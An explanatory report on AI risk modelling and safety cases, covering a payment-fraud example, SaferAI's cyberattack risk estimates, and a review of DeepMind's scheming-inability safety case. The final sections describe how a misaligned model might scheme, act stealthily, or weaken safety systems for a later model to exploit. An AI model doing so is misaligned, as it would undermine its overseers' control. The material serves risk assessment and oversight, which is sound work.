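Now suppose the company has overlooked another way to commit the fraud. A criminal gives the assistant a supplier's stolen emails and asks it to find old invoice numbers, contact names and payment dates. The criminal then phones the help desk of the customer's accounting software, uses these details to answer the security questions, and has the bank details changed. Nobody sends a forged request. If this happens with a probability of 0.005 a year, independently of the other route, the total risk without safeguards is

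$$1 - (1 - 0.0028)(1 - 0.005) \approx 0.0078$$

The safeguard against forged requests now helps much less:

| | Yearly risk, help desk overlooked | Yearly risk, help desk included |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.0028 | 0.0078 |
| Safeguard stops nine in ten forged requests | 0.00028 | 0.0053 |
| Safeguard stops all forged requests | 0 | 0.005 |

Even with the safeguards in place, the risk is more than five times the board's limit. All the evidence in the safety case is still true, including that the safeguards stop nine out of ten forged requests, and the testers did nothing wrong. The conclusion fails because the help desk is a cut set of its own, so harm can happen through it even when the forged request is stopped. The request would be a path set only if the list of cut sets were complete, and the list left out the help desk.

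Minimum evidence is therefore enough only if no pathway avoids the blocked step. The company can't find this out by testing the blocked step, however thoroughly. Somebody has to ask who else can change a supplier's bank details, which is scenario building. A careful writer would state this condition as a separate claim in the safety case, such as "this fraud always requires a forged request". The evidence for that claim would have to come from a search for other pathways.

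A risk modeller who made the same omission would report 0.0028 when the true figure was nearly three times as high. If the board's limit were 0.004, the modeller would wrongly approve the assistant even without safeguards. So the example doesn't show that risk models are more reliable than safety cases. The modeller does have an advantage, because the job includes looking for more routes, whereas a safety-case writer who hasn't stated the condition has no obvious reason to look.

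### Why the two kinds of work stayed apart

The explanation with the most direct support is that researchers quantify whatever they can measure. Touzet and colleagues write that, in practice, the choice of which steps in a scenario to quantify depends more on what can be measured than on which step is most important. In the fraud example, the company can test thousands of forged requests overnight but has no test for help desks at other companies, so it will end up with precise figures for the request and none for the larger danger.

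*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and reached a similar view. It describes scenario work and estimation as "decoupled", often running as independent projects. But it presents the reliance on available data as a result of the separation, while Touzet and colleagues' account makes it look more like a cause. The reliance is probably both. The two papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Ziosi and colleagues note a related problem, which is that companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on what models can do and how they tend to behave. This can hide the effects of settings, access and connections to other software.

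Touzet and colleagues also say that safety cases absorbed much of the scenario work. Researchers put their effort into adapting safety cases to AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their policies. A company that believes its safety case already contains the scenarios has little reason to make a separate map of how harm can happen. This last point is an inference, but it follows closely from what they report.

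The shortage of incident data is well documented, but the sources describe it as an obstacle to estimation and don't claim that it caused the two kinds of work to develop separately. Murray and colleagues found too few reports of AI incidents for robust quantitative analysis, and reports about old models may be of little use for assessing new ones. Jackson and colleagues found that the databases security specialists use to track software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. The shortage probably discouraged scenario writers from thinking about numbers, because there is little point in dividing a scenario into steps that an expert could estimate if nobody has figures for most of them.

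The breadth of general-purpose AI probably had a similar effect. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace analysts can usually specify and limit the ways a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a model that people use for almost anything. With so many possible failures, some researchers described a wide range of dangers in words, and others chose a small area where they could calculate risk. Touzet and colleagues observe that published scenario exercises usually cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

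The history of older industries makes it reasonable to infer that the methods stayed separate in AI because they had different users, but no source documents this. Jackson and colleagues think even two questions about the same danger, such as whether it exceeds a limit and which safeguard would reduce it most, may need different risk models.

The researchers also came from different fields. Jackson and colleagues trace AI risk modelling to five traditions, several of which had only part of what was needed. Cybersecurity analysts had ways to estimate how often attacks happen and what they cost, but had designed them for human attackers. Researchers on catastrophic AI risk had increasingly detailed scenarios but few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

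Different users and backgrounds can't fully explain why the two methods developed separately, because nuclear regulators also had several kinds of question and ended up requiring several kinds of analysis. AI developers faced no comparable demand in the early years. The EU's code of practice now calls for both risk modelling and risk estimation from the developers of the most advanced models. It also calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

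### If hazard analysis comes first

A safety engineer could reply that Touzet and colleagues have described a bad safety case. If the safety case is developed from risk management, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, its writer should already have a list of hazards.

Bowen and colleagues wrote that, under British defence standards from 1997, evaluators need to confirm only "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading, since the military keeps reassessing its equipment until it is scrapped. Touzet and colleagues describe safety cases in a very similar way. They cite no source for their phrase about the minimum set of evidence, and it is a weak definition of safety cases in general.

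The argument works better as a description of what AI researchers have written since 2024, and here Feakins and colleagues largely agree with it. They find that AI safety cases consist mostly of the argument, made after a model is finished, that testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. An aircraft maker couldn't rely on that argument. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

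Mylius argues that developers who don't look for hazards systematically cannot be highly confident that they have found all the significant ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise holds that a robust safety case requires understanding how the system could cause harm.

The AI literature allows for such an analysis. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the first item of evidence is a risk identification report, which sets out the method, a classification of risks and an outside check. But the report is described in one line of a table, and the developer has to choose the method.

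Mylius shows how STPA, the method he tried on a company with an untrusted AI agent, could instead structure the whole argument. He starts with the claim that the system is safe to use in a certain setting, then works down through losses, hazards, unsafe actions and their causes to evidence that a safeguard deals with each cause.

For the payment fraud, the loss is money sent to a criminal, and one action to examine is changing a supplier's bank details. The analyst has to list everyone who can do this, so the help desk ought to be on the list. The help desk's action would be unsafe if, for example, it changed the details for a caller who isn't the supplier. That could happen if the caller got the answers to the security questions from the assistant.

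A safety case built this way follows the causal structure from top to bottom. That counts against Touzet and colleagues' claim that the two structures are fundamentally different, but it supports their practical advice, because somebody has to do the causal analysis before building the safety case. The method also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. If the diagram includes the customer's accounts department but not the firm that supplies its software, it again omits the help desk.

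Feakins and colleagues' own example has a similar gap. Their diagram starts from the dangers that a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and that it could pretend to share its developers' goals. It then lays out evidence about each from development, release and later use. This works well for dangers already on the list, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how developers should decide what belongs on it.

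### What a search for defeaters can find

Another reply is that writers of modern safety cases must already look for defeaters, which can bring in failures they had missed. Touzet and colleagues agree that this helps, but argue that the writers then record failures according to the claims they threaten, which leaves an incomplete picture of how events could unfold.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case that fits this description. Its defeaters came from a review of those in an earlier case, a group brainstorm and problems noticed during writing. They are listed in a table by the part of the argument each one targets. A reviewer can use such a table to check whether every claim has an answer to the objections against it, but it is much less useful for tracing how one failure might lead to another.

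As with the Nimrod's hot air duct, critics may never think of the help desk if no stated claim concerns it. But if the safety case states that this fraud always requires a forged request, the obvious question is whether it could be done without one. Bloomfield and Rushby also envisage countercases, which are arguments for the opposite conclusion. Someone arguing that the assistant is unsafe might start by asking how to steal the money, and would then be more likely to think of the help desk.

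*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* sets a strict rule that an open defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, but in practice the rule works only for objections that somebody has raised. The paper also calls for a quick way to investigate new threats after release, which is sensible because a criminal may be the first to think of the help desk.

A developer can also make a safety case less sensitive to omissions by relying on more than one safeguard. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* judges that many of its defeaters would have been fatal to an argument from inability alone. They mattered less in this safety case because it relied heavily on controls and other safeguards.

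The fraud example suggests that this works only if the extra safeguard is in the right place. A second filter for forged requests would do nothing about the help desk. But suppose the company monitors accounts and shuts down nine out of ten fraudsters before the assistant has given them any help, whatever they ask for. The combined risk from both routes falls from 0.0078 to 0.00078, which is within the board's limit even without the filter. The company wouldn't need to know about the help desk, because both routes begin with someone using the assistant. However, the figure of nine out of ten may be too high. Honest customers also search old emails for invoice numbers, so a monitor might catch far fewer of the criminals who use the help desk.

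### If no list can be complete

Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually when a general-purpose system is widely available. If they are right, it seems unfair to criticise safety cases for not doing this, and scenario builders have the same problem. Murray and colleagues say they designed their method to map all possible scenarios, but they model only a selection of their 560 combinations.

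Murray and colleagues also leave out a standard correction called a "leak" term, which is the probability that the harm happens by some route the model doesn't include. It serves much the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's extra line for "other" scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero to keep their first version simple. In the fraud example, a leak of 0.005 would have given the right total without anyone thinking of the help desk, but an analyst who hadn't thought of it would have had no particular reason to choose 0.005.

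An incomplete list of scenarios is still useful. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model with missing scenarios may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk. This can be enough to identify the main dangers or compare safeguards, but an assessor needs an upper bound to show that the risk is below a limit. In the fraud example, the first estimate of 0.0028 was too low, but it was already above the board's limit of 0.001, so it correctly showed that the assistant was too risky without safeguards. The later estimate of 0.00028 was below the limit, but it did not show that the actual risk was, because uncounted routes could push the total above it.

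This asymmetry makes it hard to turn a risk model directly into a safety case. It also reveals a strength of safety cases that Touzet and colleagues don't discuss. An argument about a step that every route to harm must include also covers routes nobody has listed. If the assistant could neither read emails nor write anything a fraudster could use, the company wouldn't need to know about the help desk. This is part of the appeal of inability arguments, and of keeping a dangerous model away from the public altogether. Such an argument holds only if every route does include that step.

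Although no list of the ways harm can happen will be complete, analysts should still look for the ones they can foresee. Anyone who had spent an afternoon asking how a supplier's bank details get changed would probably have found the danger at the help desk. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release, which would make this search more manageable. If an assistant handles invoices for verified firms, an analyst can list the people and programs able to redirect a payment, but if anyone can use a model for any purpose, the analyst has to work out what people might use it for before looking for the harms.

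## A method that joins pathways to numbers, tried on cyberattacks in December 2025

Researchers at SaferAI narrowed the problem to one kind of misuse, cyberattacks in which AI helps the attacker, and followed the pathways all the way to an estimate in dollars. Murray and colleagues described the method, and in December 2025 much the same team tried it out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of nine kinds of attack. They followed six steps:

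1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly damage.

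### Nine scenarios out of 560

The team described each attack by its actor, target and method. They sorted actors into five levels, from amateurs to the best government hackers, using a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They grouped targets using official American and British lists of essential industries. For the methods, they started with the real incidents that Rodriguez and colleagues had analysed, then asked cybersecurity experts to help add detail, because a label such as "phishing" covers only one step of an attack.

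The team used four rules to reduce the 560 possible combinations to nine. They favoured attacks that had been common and dropped unrealistic ones (amateurs can't usually attack a power grid), those in which they expected AI to make little difference, and near-duplicates.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms and regional banks | Payment fraud |
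| One to three people with about $10,000 | Organisations that hold sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Theft of passwords to sell to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks and online businesses | Flooding a service with traffic |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
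| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Large companies | Ransomware |
| A leading state-backed group | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| A leading state-backed group | An electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| The top hacking unit of a leading state | A maker of missiles and aircraft | Espionage |

The first scenario resembles the fraud that the office assistant might make easier. It draws on real cases, including one in which a man redirected $470,000 of invoice payments by posing as a construction company's employee. The two ransomware scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. The team could therefore examine whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

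The rules exclude attacks that have never happened. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the numbers of attackers and attempts without AI are both zero, so there is no baseline for the figures with AI. Murray and colleagues accepted this because they were looking only twelve months ahead and expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total in that time.

Under the third rule, the team kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the number in which it turned out to help is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. The risks from the nine scenarios also can't be added up to give the total risk from cyberattacks, because the team had to define each scenario narrowly to estimate it. They counted all harm in dollars, so deaths from an attack on a power grid would not appear separately.

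### Four factors

For each scenario, the expected yearly damage is a product:

$$\text{damage} = N \times f \times p \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. An example with invented numbers shows how small changes in each factor build up:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase |
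|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 | 19% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 | 23% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 | 48% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 | 10% |
| Yearly damage | $20 million | $52.8 million | × 2.64 | 100% |

The uplift is $32.8 million a year. Murray and colleagues divide it among the factors using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The probability of success accounts for $\ln 1.6 / \ln 2.64$, or 48%, of the uplift.

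The team calculated that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue widely used by security specialists, which sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. The team kept the categories in which a failure would stop the attack, and asked for the probability that each step would succeed, assuming the previous step had succeeded. The 5% in the example might come from three steps with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 40%.

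The assumption about earlier steps guards against the mistake made with the reactor backups. An attacker skilled enough to get in is more likely than the average attacker to complete the next step, so multiplying average success rates would underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

Murray and colleagues were less careful with the four main factors, which they treated as independent of one another. They accept that more criminals would probably try an attack that works more often. If the rise in the success rate from 5% to 8% attracted 50% more groups, the yearly damage in the example would be $79.2 million instead of $52.8 million.

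Defenders would react too, but the risk models keep defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates that summer, so defences were changing too.

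An expert asked directly for the yearly damage could allow for all these reactions at once, but nobody could then see which part of the estimate other experts disputed. Splitting an attack into steps makes each question easier. However, as Murray and colleagues point out, every expert may picture a different route through the attack, so the combined figures may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

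### The baseline

The estimates for attacks without AI came from police and government reports, security companies and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI much. These sources have large gaps. Figures on how often attacks fail are especially rare, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often stay silent to protect their reputations.

An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a specialist can spot a planted error more easily than a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

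### From a test score to a rung on a ladder

The team looked at more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench has about 40 capture-the-flag exercises. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither tests an AI model's ability to deceive people, which is central to payment fraud and useful in several other scenarios.

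Asking experts about every possible score would take too long, so the team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and assumed that an AI model that can do one task can also do all the easier ones. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench has no such record, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the results, and asked an expert to check part of the list.

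Placing a real AI model on the ladder takes some arithmetic. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's Codex, which had found five of the flaws. These stood at ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, and

$$3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113$$

Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and rank 15 would take the total to 120. The team therefore treated Codex as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

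In fact Codex had done only two of those fourteen tasks, plus three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, which seems to understate the problem. The estimates for "current AI" describe a hypothetical model that reliably does easy tasks and never does hard ones, but Codex was erratic. An erratic model might be more useful to a patient attacker, who needs only one flaw, or less useful to one who has to get every step right. Codex may also have been less erratic than it looks, if the difficulty ranking was wrong.

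### Nine experts and one scenario

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In a typical question, they estimated how likely the criminals would be to complete a certain step with full access to an AI model that could do a named benchmark task but nothing harder.

Each answer had four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. With five tasks for each of ten factors, each expert gave 50 answers, or 200 numbers. The experts answered alone, met online to discuss their reasons with help from people with a record of accurate forecasting, and then answered again.

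The experts' discussion raised factors that a test score can't measure. Some doubted that AI would bring many new criminals into ransomware, since the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established gang. One gang, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could work without a gang. The experts also disagreed at length over whether an AI model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom, and many found this hard to judge from hacking exercises.

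The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't go above 1, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

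The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some were evidently much better than others at judging how unsure to be. Because this test compares experts only with each other, even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the group was right.

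### Language models as estimators

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken months of specialists' time. The team instead had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. They first compared the model's answers with those of the nine people on the ransomware scenario.

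The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Both started from the same baseline, which makes this agreement less impressive. The model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half as large, the total is an eighth as large. The human estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

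The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the real ones did. They may have agreed because they were right, or because the same language model played all five. As the imagined AI became more capable, the human experts allowed for more and more extreme outcomes, while the language model's uncertainty stayed about the same and was lowest for the AI that existed at the time. Estimates about technology that doesn't exist yet should be less certain, so the human pattern looks more sensible.

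The language model's answers were inconsistent for some factors, where it estimated less uplift from an AI that could do a harder task, although the instructions said that this AI could do all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that these estimates may have reflected how relevant the named task was, or a more accurate ranking of difficulty than their own. They also point out that the people saw all five tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers.

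Nobody knows whether the people's estimates or the language model's were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the model's totals may be too low, but the only evidence for this is that people gave higher totals. In earlier trials, the model's answers had resembled those of the more cautious human experts.

### Combining the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The results form a spread of possible totals. Each round uses only one expert because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect many attempts, and mixing different experts' answers would lose that connection.

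The result is a range for the *average* yearly damage, and its width shows how unsure the experts are about that average. Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's curve, it doesn't give the chance of an unusually bad year.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of damage above a certain amount, and that experts probably give too little weight to rare disasters when they estimate an average. They recommend modelling such disasters separately.

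### What the nine risk models showed

In the risk models, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers used the AI of October 2025. It would rise considerably further if they had AI that could do essentially every task in both benchmarks.

Payment fraud by amateurs had the largest uplift from the AI of the time. The language model's stated reason was that AI can write personalized emails and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but neither benchmark measures those abilities, so the result comes mainly from one language model's assumptions about AI rather than from the benchmark scores.

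The risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. In some answers, the language model reasoned that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges often had a long tail of high values, and the language model tended to replace them with narrow, symmetric ranges.

Invented figures for a ransom payment show how much this matters. The team calculated the average of such a quantity as

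$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the range and $m$ is the most likely value. Suppose that the most likely payment without AI is $1 million and the range is $0.5 million to $10 million. The average is then about $2.4 million. Now suppose an estimator thinks that AI will raise the most likely payment to $1.2 million, but gives a range of $0.9 million to $1.6 million. The average falls to about $1.2 million. The estimator expects AI to make things worse, and the risk model reports that the payments have halved.

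The same effect probably makes the uplift too small in some other scenarios. Murray and colleagues say it also explains why certain factors seemed to get worse for the attacker even where total risk rose.

None of the four factors stood out as the main cause of uplift. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be unimportant or even negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, according to the language model's output because more attacks bring a greater risk of being caught and require more equipment. AI of the time raised the probability of success in all the scenarios except data theft and espionage. It did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

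The results were unclear on whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. More ransomware groups attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms barely rose. More saboteurs targeted large electricity companies, but successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

Uncertainty increased with the AI's abilities in almost every scenario. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, a few very high values pulled the average up so far that more than three-quarters of the simulated totals were below it. Knowing one factor exactly would not have reduced the uncertainty much, because all four contributed to it.

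Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still show which risks deserve attention first. That is reasonable for the ransomware scenario that people estimated. It is more doubtful across the nine scenarios, because a ranking depends on the differences between them, and the treatment of lopsided ranges alone could have reversed some of those differences. Critics can find and correct such a fault because the estimates are published.

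### When the ladder runs out

"Current AI" in these results means AI from October 2025. By then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 Cybench exercises Anthropic tried it on, and the best BountyBench result known was from Codex, which found five flaws. The BountyBench figure was already out of date because nobody had updated the public results for newer AI models.

By December 2026 those scores no longer described the strongest AI. A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a hardened simulated network, would presumably score near the top of both benchmarks. This is an inference, because breaking into a network is a different task from those in the benchmarks. The team's procedure would also need the model's result on each benchmark task. But the estimates for fully solved benchmarks are now a better starting point than the ones labelled "current".

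Unfortunately, these estimates are also the least certain, because the experts made them when no such AI existed. Anyone repeating the exercise today could show the experts what the new models have done.

The estimated risk also stops rising once an AI model can do the hardest benchmark task, because a better model gets the same score. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardened network, which must matter to anyone defending a company, but SaferAI's risk models would give both the same estimate if both can do all the benchmark tasks.

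For this reason, Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks that AI had not yet mastered. They hoped that linking risk to benchmark scores would keep the estimates useful as AI improved. The estimates do stay useful until AI reaches the top score, but then somebody has to find harder tests and ask the experts again.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

A forecast of more damage from AI can be compared with what criminals later did, but for most of 2026 there was little to compare it with. In September, Martin reported that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. But Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, noted that experts had still not seen the number of flaws attackers exploited rise in line with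 the number being discovered.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining automated tools, originally built to test defences, with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

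Several of these details fit the assumptions behind the risk models. The team assumed that attackers could get full use of an AI model despite its safeguards, and open models and resold access are two ways to do that. They also expected familiar attacks to matter more than new ones over the following year. Cheap tools that can run nonstop fit less well, because they should mainly increase the number of attempts, a factor that never ranked first in SaferAI's results. The NCSC gave no figures for attempts, so this is only weak evidence of a mismatch.

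As a test of the estimates, the rise is weak evidence. Almost anyone would have predicted it. The NCSC itself had forecast, without numbers, that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems with known flaws by 2027. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure makes the point. Suppose that a marked rise had a 95% probability if SaferAI's estimates were about right and an 85% probability if they were badly wrong. The measure is then

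$$\frac{0.95 - 0.85}{0.95 + 0.85} \approx 0.06$$

which is close to zero. The absence of any rise would have been more informative. Murray and colleagues say that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and nothing visible happens, that is strong evidence against the model.

AI-assisted attacks could increase even without any uplift. Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a month, ten of them with AI, and a few months later they still make 100 but use AI for 60. AI-assisted attacks have increased sixfold, while the total and perhaps the damage are unchanged. The NCSC says the tools make attackers more capable, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but we can't rule it out from a count of AI-assisted attacks.

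Totals have the opposite problem, because they change for many reasons. *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* (Quinn) reports that the agency dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Since the number had already more than doubled a year before the autumn of 2026, another doubling would not be clear evidence of the newest AI's effect.

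### What a real test would have to count

SaferAI's work contains at least one prediction specific enough to check. It concerns a ransomware scenario involving double extortion, in which criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI can complete every task in BountyBench, the number of these attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

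To check this and the rest of the estimate, someone would need figures for each factor, from before and after attackers got the new AI:

| Factor | What to count |
|---|---|
| Attackers | Active groups, including those that don't use AI |
| Attempts | Failed as well as successful attacks by each group |
| Probability of success | The share of attempts that get past each step |
| Damage | Ransoms and repair costs, including those of victims who keep quiet |

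Some of this data exists. NCC Group's *Cyber attack methods evolve in November despite attack volume plateauing* (2025) counted 583 ransomware attacks worldwide in November 2025 and attributed 17% of them, about 100, to a gang called Qilin. A researcher could follow such counts through 2026. But they don't separate small victims from large ones, and the attacker in SaferAI's scenario is a small group working as a gang's partner, not the gang itself. If Qilin's total doubled, the gang might have twice as many partners, or the same partners might be attacking twice as often.

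Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention a gang called Cl0p, which used to both lock and steal files but now increasingly just steals them. If other gangs did the same, double extortion could become rarer while ransom demands became more common, and the prediction would fail for a reason unrelated to AI.

The tester would also have to know which AI the attackers had, and when. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the best open and the best closed models at each date, since criminals may use them differently. AI and crime are both changing all the time, so it is hard to attribute a jump in attacks to a particular advance. In the risk models, every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. So if the damage turned out lower than predicted, a defender of the estimates could reply that criminals had not caught up yet, unless someone had also measured how many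 of them were using AI.

Murray and colleagues think the clearest test would be a controlled trial in which some people attempt a hacking task with AI and others without it, with SaferAI publishing its prediction beforehand. A trial could check the probabilities of success but could not show how many more people would turn to crime. The nine experts disagreed most about quantities of that kind.

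## Reviewers test a published safety case with their own list of pathways, 2026

SaferAI's cyberattack estimates are hard to check because nobody counts most of what criminals do. A published safety case is easier to examine because a critic can dispute it line by line. In April 2026, a team of six examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing it with their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm.

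### Why one missing ability would be enough

DeepMind's safety case is about scheming, the secret pursuit of unintended goals, by Gemini 2.5 Pro when it is used inside the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind argues that a misaligned model (one with such goals) would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth, or acting without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness, or some knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

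With $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

This is a minimum-evidence argument. In fault-tree terms, DeepMind claimed that every cut set contains both abilities, which makes each ability a path set by itself. If that is right, good evidence that either ability is missing rules out every kind of sabotage by a misaligned model, including kinds nobody has thought of. DeepMind also did not have to prove that the model has good goals, which is harder than showing that it failed a test.

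The argument then depends on whether severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. For stealth, DeepMind compared the model with its employees. It argued that people under ordinary oversight can't severely harm a company unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good. For awareness, DeepMind cited a consensus among experts. It also listed doubts, including that an AI works faster than a person and might get weaker oversight. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months.

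### Four pathways

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. They followed Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield also co-wrote the review. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

DeepMind's paper describes three threats in prose: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It doesn't list hazards with their causes and severities, or describe the tools, permissions and people around the model. The reviewers therefore did this work themselves. They brainstormed pathways as a group and developed four of them. They call two of these precursor pathways, which weaken a company's defences and make later harm more likely. The other two are harm-materialisation pathways, which lead to the harm itself.

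| Pathway | Class | Does the model need awareness? | Does it need stealth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model takes advantage | Precursor | Probably | Generally not |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand what it is doing | Precursor | No | No |
| A misaligned model causes the harm directly | Harm | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed |
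| An employee's mistake gives the model too much access | Harm | No | No |

The entries for direct harm reflect a complaint that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself. In real use, a model has instructions, a memory and tools, which could supply some of what it lacks.

The pathway through an employee's mistake is the most awkward for DeepMind. In one of the reviewers' examples, an engineer lets an AI agent change the settings of an important service. The change passes the automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and the service later fails for customers such as hospitals and airlines. The agent doesn't have to hide anything or know anything about itself. The reviewers called their examples of this kind moderately plausible if the company adds no further safeguards. They gave no probabilities, so their list of pathways is not a risk model.

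Whether an employee's mistake refutes the safety case depends on what DeepMind meant to claim. In the paper's diagram, DeepMind claims without exceptions that the model cannot "cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper's text mostly discusses harm through scheming, and a badly chosen setting is not scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had intended the broader claim, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's goals.

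### What two accidents refute

The reviewers also looked for historical exceptions to the comparison with employees, and found two clear ones. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases the people responsible had legitimate access and didn't need stealth, and ordinary checks failed to stop them.

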